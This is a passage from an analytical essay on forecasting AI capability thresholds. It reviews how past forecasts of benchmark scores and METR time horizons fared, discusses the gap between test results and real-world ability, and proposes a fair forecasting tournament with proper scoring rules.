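This approach is weak because the early percentiles depend directly on a rate that nobody knows well. If every jump crosses the threshold, the 10th percentile is 13.8 months with a 5% yearly chance of a jump and 5.6 months with a 20% chance.

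Past results can inform the estimated rate of jumps, but only slowly. Suppose an analyst starts with a prior equivalent to seeing one jump in ten years (in the usual gamma distribution, a shape of 1 and a scale of 1/10). Three more years without a jump lower the expected rate from 0.10 to 1/13, or 0.077 a year. Histories of other capabilities add evidence if the analyst treats them as similar. The analyst can start from whichever base rate in the previous section matches the kind of score being forecast.

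The analyst also has to assume a cause for the jumps. A constant rate per year suits jumps caused by new training methods. If jumps come from scale, a rate per tenfold increase in compute is more natural, and a developer that doubles the growth rate of its spending would reach them sooner. In either case, a simulation should place jumps at planned release dates instead of spreading them through the year.

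### Finer scores and more frequent tests

A sceptic could reply that a developer should improve its measurements instead of guessing a jump rate. If finer scores show a gradual rise instead of a jump, as they did for some published results, an ordinary emulator can fit it and the analyst has less need for a special prior.

This is the better answer when it works, because it replaces an assumption with data. But the scores have to cover the step that holds the model back, and the tests have to be close enough together for several results to fall on the slope. If a capability rises over 0.2 orders of magnitude of compute, tests at every doubling are 0.3 orders of magnitude apart and may miss the slope. Getting three results on the slope would require a test at about every 17% increase in compute, or every six weeks at the growth rate in the earlier examples. A developer can do that with checkpoints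 of a training run and quick automated tests, but would struggle to with full evaluations that take 20 business days each.

Frequent testing also limits how long a jump goes unnoticed. With tests every six months and a month for each evaluation, as in the earlier example, reliable tests would reveal a jump after four months on average. If the safeguards take another six months to install, the developer is unprotected for an average of ten months. Monthly tests reduce this to 7.5 months. Most of that time is spent installing the safeguards, which more frequent testing doesn't speed up.

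A jump looks less dangerous if the developer tests checkpoints and won't release or widely use a model until the results are in. The jump then delays the release, and the remaining danger comes mainly from theft and from use inside the company. Frequent testing is therefore a good substitute for forecasting jumps when the safeguards only need to be ready by release. But security against theft has to be in place before the capable model exists, so the developer still has to estimate the chance of a jump.

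## How dated forecasts have turned out

The accuracy of past forecasts gives some idea of how much to trust a predicted crossing date. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 90% of events fall inside their 90% intervals. But calibrated forecasts can still be of little use if their intervals are decades wide.

Analysts can check a forecasting method in two ways. In a backtest, they hide the most recent results, fit the method to the older ones and compare its predictions with the hidden results. This is quick, but they already know roughly how things turned out when they choose the tests, the formula and the period. Publishing forecasts in advance avoids that problem, but analysts then have to wait until the forecast date to check them.

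### Too few crossings to check the intervals

Suppose a regulator accepts a company's method if its 90% intervals contain at least eight of ten crossings. A calibrated forecaster would pass 93% of the time, but a forecaster whose intervals contain only 70% of crossings would still pass 38% of the time. If the test instead required 25 of 30 crossings, the calibrated forecaster would still pass 93% of the time and the other would pass 8% of the time.

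These calculations assume that the crossings are independent, but one new training method can raise maths, coding and cyber scores together. If the hit-or-miss results for any two crossings have correlation ρ, then n crossings provide only as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten crossings are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones and thirty to 1.9, so adding more tests from the same period barely helps.

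The intervals on long-range forecasts are almost untested. METR's series of time horizons goes back to 2019, so it covers only one complete five-year period. METR introduced the measure in March 2025, and every check of a published forecast so far covers less than two years.

### Six methods and two levels of elicitation

In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published the dated forecasts that most resemble an emulator's. They compared six ways of predicting the best models' benchmark scores. Two predict the score directly from compute or release date, using an S-shaped curve. The other four first predict general ability with a straight line, then convert that into a score with an S-shaped curve. The measure of ability is either an Elo rating or the first principal component of other test results.

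The backtest sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. Each method was fitted to the first group and used to predict the second, then fitted to the first two and used to predict the third, and so on. The table shows the typical error for the best models, on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1.

| Ability measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
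| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| First component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The forecast used the second-best path, which predicts Elo from date and then benchmark scores from Elo, because most frontier models had Elo ratings but many lacked the other test results. The backtest provides little evidence about the accuracy of longer forecasts, because some of its test periods lasted only two months.

The low-elicitation forecasts use models run with one simple scaffold, while the high-elicitation forecasts add the best public results. The outcomes below are the scores models had reached by mid-January 2026.

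| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast | High-elicitation forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 54% | 87% | nearly 80% |
| Cybench (offensive cyber) | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.73 | none | above 1 |

The software result comes from Zero Shot Press's *The November Revolution*, and the Cybench figure is Claude Opus 4.5's 32 successes on the 39 tasks that Anthropic ran. The high-elicitation forecast was closer on both benchmarks that had two forecasts. On software it was about 7 points too high, while the low-elicitation forecast was about 26 points too low. On Cybench, the benchmark closest to a dangerous capability, even the high-elicitation forecast was 16 points too low. Pimpale and colleagues had noted that few people had yet put much effort into eliciting Cybench performance, and they warned that their method did not account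 for recent gains from inference compute.

The comparison is unfair to the low-elicitation forecasts because developers got these scores with their own scaffolds. A fair test would require running models from January 2026 in the original scaffold, with its limits of 50 messages and 2 million tokens.

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast crossing dates, using 10,000 bootstrap samples:

| Crossing | Central date | 95% interval |
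|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified, high elicitation | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| 90% on Cybench, high elicitation | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| Expert baseline (1.0) on RE-Bench | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

Low elicitation moved the forecast software date almost two years later, to January 2028, but moved the Cybench date only to June 2027. Models passed the RE-Bench baseline at least 11 months before the forecast's central date. This was near the start of the forecast's interval, which was almost eight years long, or possibly before the interval began.

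### A forecast revised after seven weeks

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The longest at that point was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra set the median higher, at 24 hours, because the trend might have sped up. The 20th percentile was 15 hours and the 80th was about 40.

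Seven weeks later, after METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. If the January forecast was lognormal, its percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 0.85 doublings. The new guess was at least two doublings above the old median, so a single noisy result had moved the forecast by more than two of its original standard deviations.

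Recent models have a time horizon of about a working week, or 40 hours, according to Faisal's account of the November update from Kinniment and colleagues. That is close to Cotra's 80th percentile in January, so the original interval was reasonable even though its median was too low. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, models would have passed 24 hours two to three months before reaching 40, and would need nearly five more months to get from 40 to 100. The March guess may therefore turn out too high.

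A predicted slowdown in the growth of time horizons has also not shown up yet. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year and that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same rate as in November.

Cotra's forecast was hard to check for much of the year. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's ability. The tasks also changed before the November measurement. In an informal poll, METR staff had given only about a 60% chance that a similar question would have a clear answer. On average, they gave a 29% chance of a horizon above 32 hours.

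Cotra suggested in March that time horizons might stop being a useful measure beyond a few weeks. A month-long software project often consists of shorter jobs that people could do in parallel, so an agent that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might manage much larger projects too. If so, measured horizons could rise very quickly past that point without a matching rise in underlying ability.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

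*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scores its author's own forecasts alongside those of experts, the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

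| Question | Forecast for end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming) | 23% (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |

Todd had forecast six hours for the last of these, and in October that forecast looked on track. The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027.

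Three of Todd's five scored forecasts had intervals that contained the outcome, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. If these were 80% intervals and the errors were independent, a calibrated forecaster would do this badly or worse about a quarter of the time, so the score is weak evidence of overconfidence. The size of the misses is more informative. Todd gives two causes for them. In early 2025 Todd was unsure whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, and so forecast about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also read scores on the wrong scale, treating a rise from 2% to 4% as much smaller than one from 10% to 20%, when the two are about equally large steps. An emulator fitted in log-odds, as in the earlier examples, avoids the second mistake.

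Fast forecasts have failed too. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress from the AI Futures Project, had models reaching 85% on SWE-bench Verified in August 2025. A comment on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that they were at 75%, and in December they were still below 80%. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), also from August, concluded that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate. A plausible fast case would have produced an eight-hour time horizon by then, but GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. Six months later, Opus 4.6 passed eight hours. Anyone who had corrected for the errors visible in August 2025 would have forecast slower progress just before it sped up.

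### Benchmarks against real work

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that these forecasts track the wrong thing. Naam's main evidence is that extrapolated METR horizons are 33 to 41 times as long as horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google. The gap was also widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

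The OpenAI data come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how its researchers use coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

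We can estimate rough horizons from these figures by placing each group at its middle on a logarithmic scale and drawing METR's logistic curve through the two points. On this estimate, the 50% horizon rose from 51 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's 3.6 months but still fast. The 80% horizon rose only from 13 to 16 minutes.

The 80% horizon is sensitive to small changes in the data because it lies far below the two groups of tasks that determine the curve. If the October success rate on the longer tasks were 30% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 36 minutes, while the 50% horizon would change only from 2.2 to 2.4 hours. The 50% horizon is therefore the better one to compare with METR's working week, which is about 18 times longer.

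Some of that gap may come from the tasks people give the agents. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the figures do not measure changes in ability alone. People tend to delegate harder work as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Some tasks may also be impossible as assigned, an objection Naam addresses in an addendum. If one task in five were impossible, the 50% horizon on the rest would be 4.1 hours and the 80% horizon 44 minutes. METR's figure would still be about ten times longer.

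Other evidence supports Naam's claim that benchmark extrapolations overstate practical ability. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capability index, met the standard expected of an employee. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The case for Naam's claim is strong, but the exact factor by which extrapolations overstate ability is not well established, and Naam has little data from Anthropic.

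### Too slow on the test, too fast on the task

Todd and Naam can both be right, because a test score can rise faster than forecasters expect while the ability it is supposed to measure rises more slowly than the score. Developers can use reinforcement learning most easily on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and evaluators prefer those tasks for the same reason. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check.

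Suppose a forecaster predicts that models will reach a 24-hour horizon on a test at the end of 2026, and treats this as the date when they can do a 24-hour job. If models reach that horizon in September 2026, the forecast was about three months too late for the test. If ability on real work lags the test by 18 months, models can't do the job until March 2028, so the forecast was about 15 months too early for the job. Moving the forecast to September would correct the error on the test but make the forecast 18 months too early for the job.

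The required reliability also matters. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, models would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It predicted that the 90% horizon on the same tasks would be closer to hours or days. A company that needs dependable work would wait for 90% reliability, while an attacker who can try repeatedly may need only 50%.

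The lag between test results and real ability should differ between dangerous capabilities. An exploit either works or it doesn't, so cyber tests may stay fairly close to real ability, at least against undefended targets. Planning a long attack or guiding a novice through laboratory work involves more judgement, so the lag may be longer. A developer should estimate the lag separately for each threshold.

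### What the errors imply for an emulator

The most common mistake of the past two years was about the rate of progress, and an emulator with a fixed trend handles this badly. Suppose horizons doubled every seven months under the old trend and double every four under the new one, and an analyst forecasts halfway between the two rates. If the new trend continues, the forecast will be 0.6 doublings too low after one year, 1.3 after two and 1.9 after three. The Gaussian process's uncertainty levels off at σ however large the error becomes, so the analyst should give the trend's slope its own distribution.

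The analyst should also let that slope change for several tests at once. If the errors for maths, coding and cyber are independent, the emulator will assign almost no probability to all three accelerating together. Developers test maths often, and a shared error would also let a surprising maths result change the cyber forecast before the next cyber evaluation.

Widening the forecast intervals is safer than moving them all earlier by the average recent error. Moving them would have helped in early 2026, but most of the evidence for doing so comes from a single change in the pace of progress, and the fast forecasts for 2025 were too early. For planning safeguards, it is safer to put most of the extra width on the early side, because an unexpectedly early jump like Mythos Preview's does the most harm. A forecast of real-world danger also needs a distribution for the lag between a model passing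 a test and being able to do the corresponding real-world task.

### A fair test

A fair comparison would give every method the same data and test its forecasts on results nobody had yet seen. It should include a straight-line trend in log-odds, a scaling law with uncertain constants, and three Gaussian processes: one with a constant mean, one with a logistic mean, and one with a logistic mean and possible jumps. It should also include a panel of human forecasters, to show whether any method improves on human judgement.

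At the start of each quarter, the organisers would freeze the data and publish every method's code and forecasts. They could also run the test on past quarters for quicker results, using only scores available at each cutoff. Language models should be included only in the live version, because their training data may contain the past outcomes.

The targets would be the first dates on which any public model reaches 20%, 50% and 80% on about a dozen tests, within 3, 12, 24 and 36 months. At least a third of the tests should be cyber or biological proxies, and some should be tests that every current model fails. The organisers would fix each test's tasks, scaffold and token budget, and would keep running the old version alongside any replacement. A second set of targets would use real work, such as the share of a fixed sample of research tasks that agents complete without help. This would directly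 measure the lag between success on tests and success on real tasks.

The scoring rule should be proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. Nguyen and Fithian used proper rules to compare time-horizon curves. For crossing dates, the organisers could take the probability each method gives for a crossing by each of several checkpoints. The score would be the average squared difference between those probabilities and the outcomes, counted as 1 if the crossing has happened by that checkpoint and 0 if it hasn't, so lower scores are better.

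| | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of crossing by 6, 12, 18 and 24 months | 10%, 50%, 90%, 99% | 25%, 45%, 65%, 80% |
| Score if models cross at 9 months | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Score if models cross at 20 months | 0.27 | 0.18 |

The narrow forecast scores better if it is about right, but scores worse by a larger margin if it is wrong. This rule treats early and late errors alike, so developers also need a score for the date by which they plan to have safeguards ready. With the nine-to-one weights from the earlier example, the matching rule gives nine penalty points for each month the crossing comes before the planned date and one for each month it comes after. A plan for month 12 would get 27 penalty points if models cross at month 9 and 8 if they cross at month 20. Forecasters again do best by stating their 10th percentile for the crossing date.

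Crossings in the same period are correlated, so the organisers should judge the difference between methods by resampling whole periods instead of single crossings. If the first forecasts were due on 1 January 2027, the three-month results would be available by April 2027 and the 36-month results at the start of 2030.
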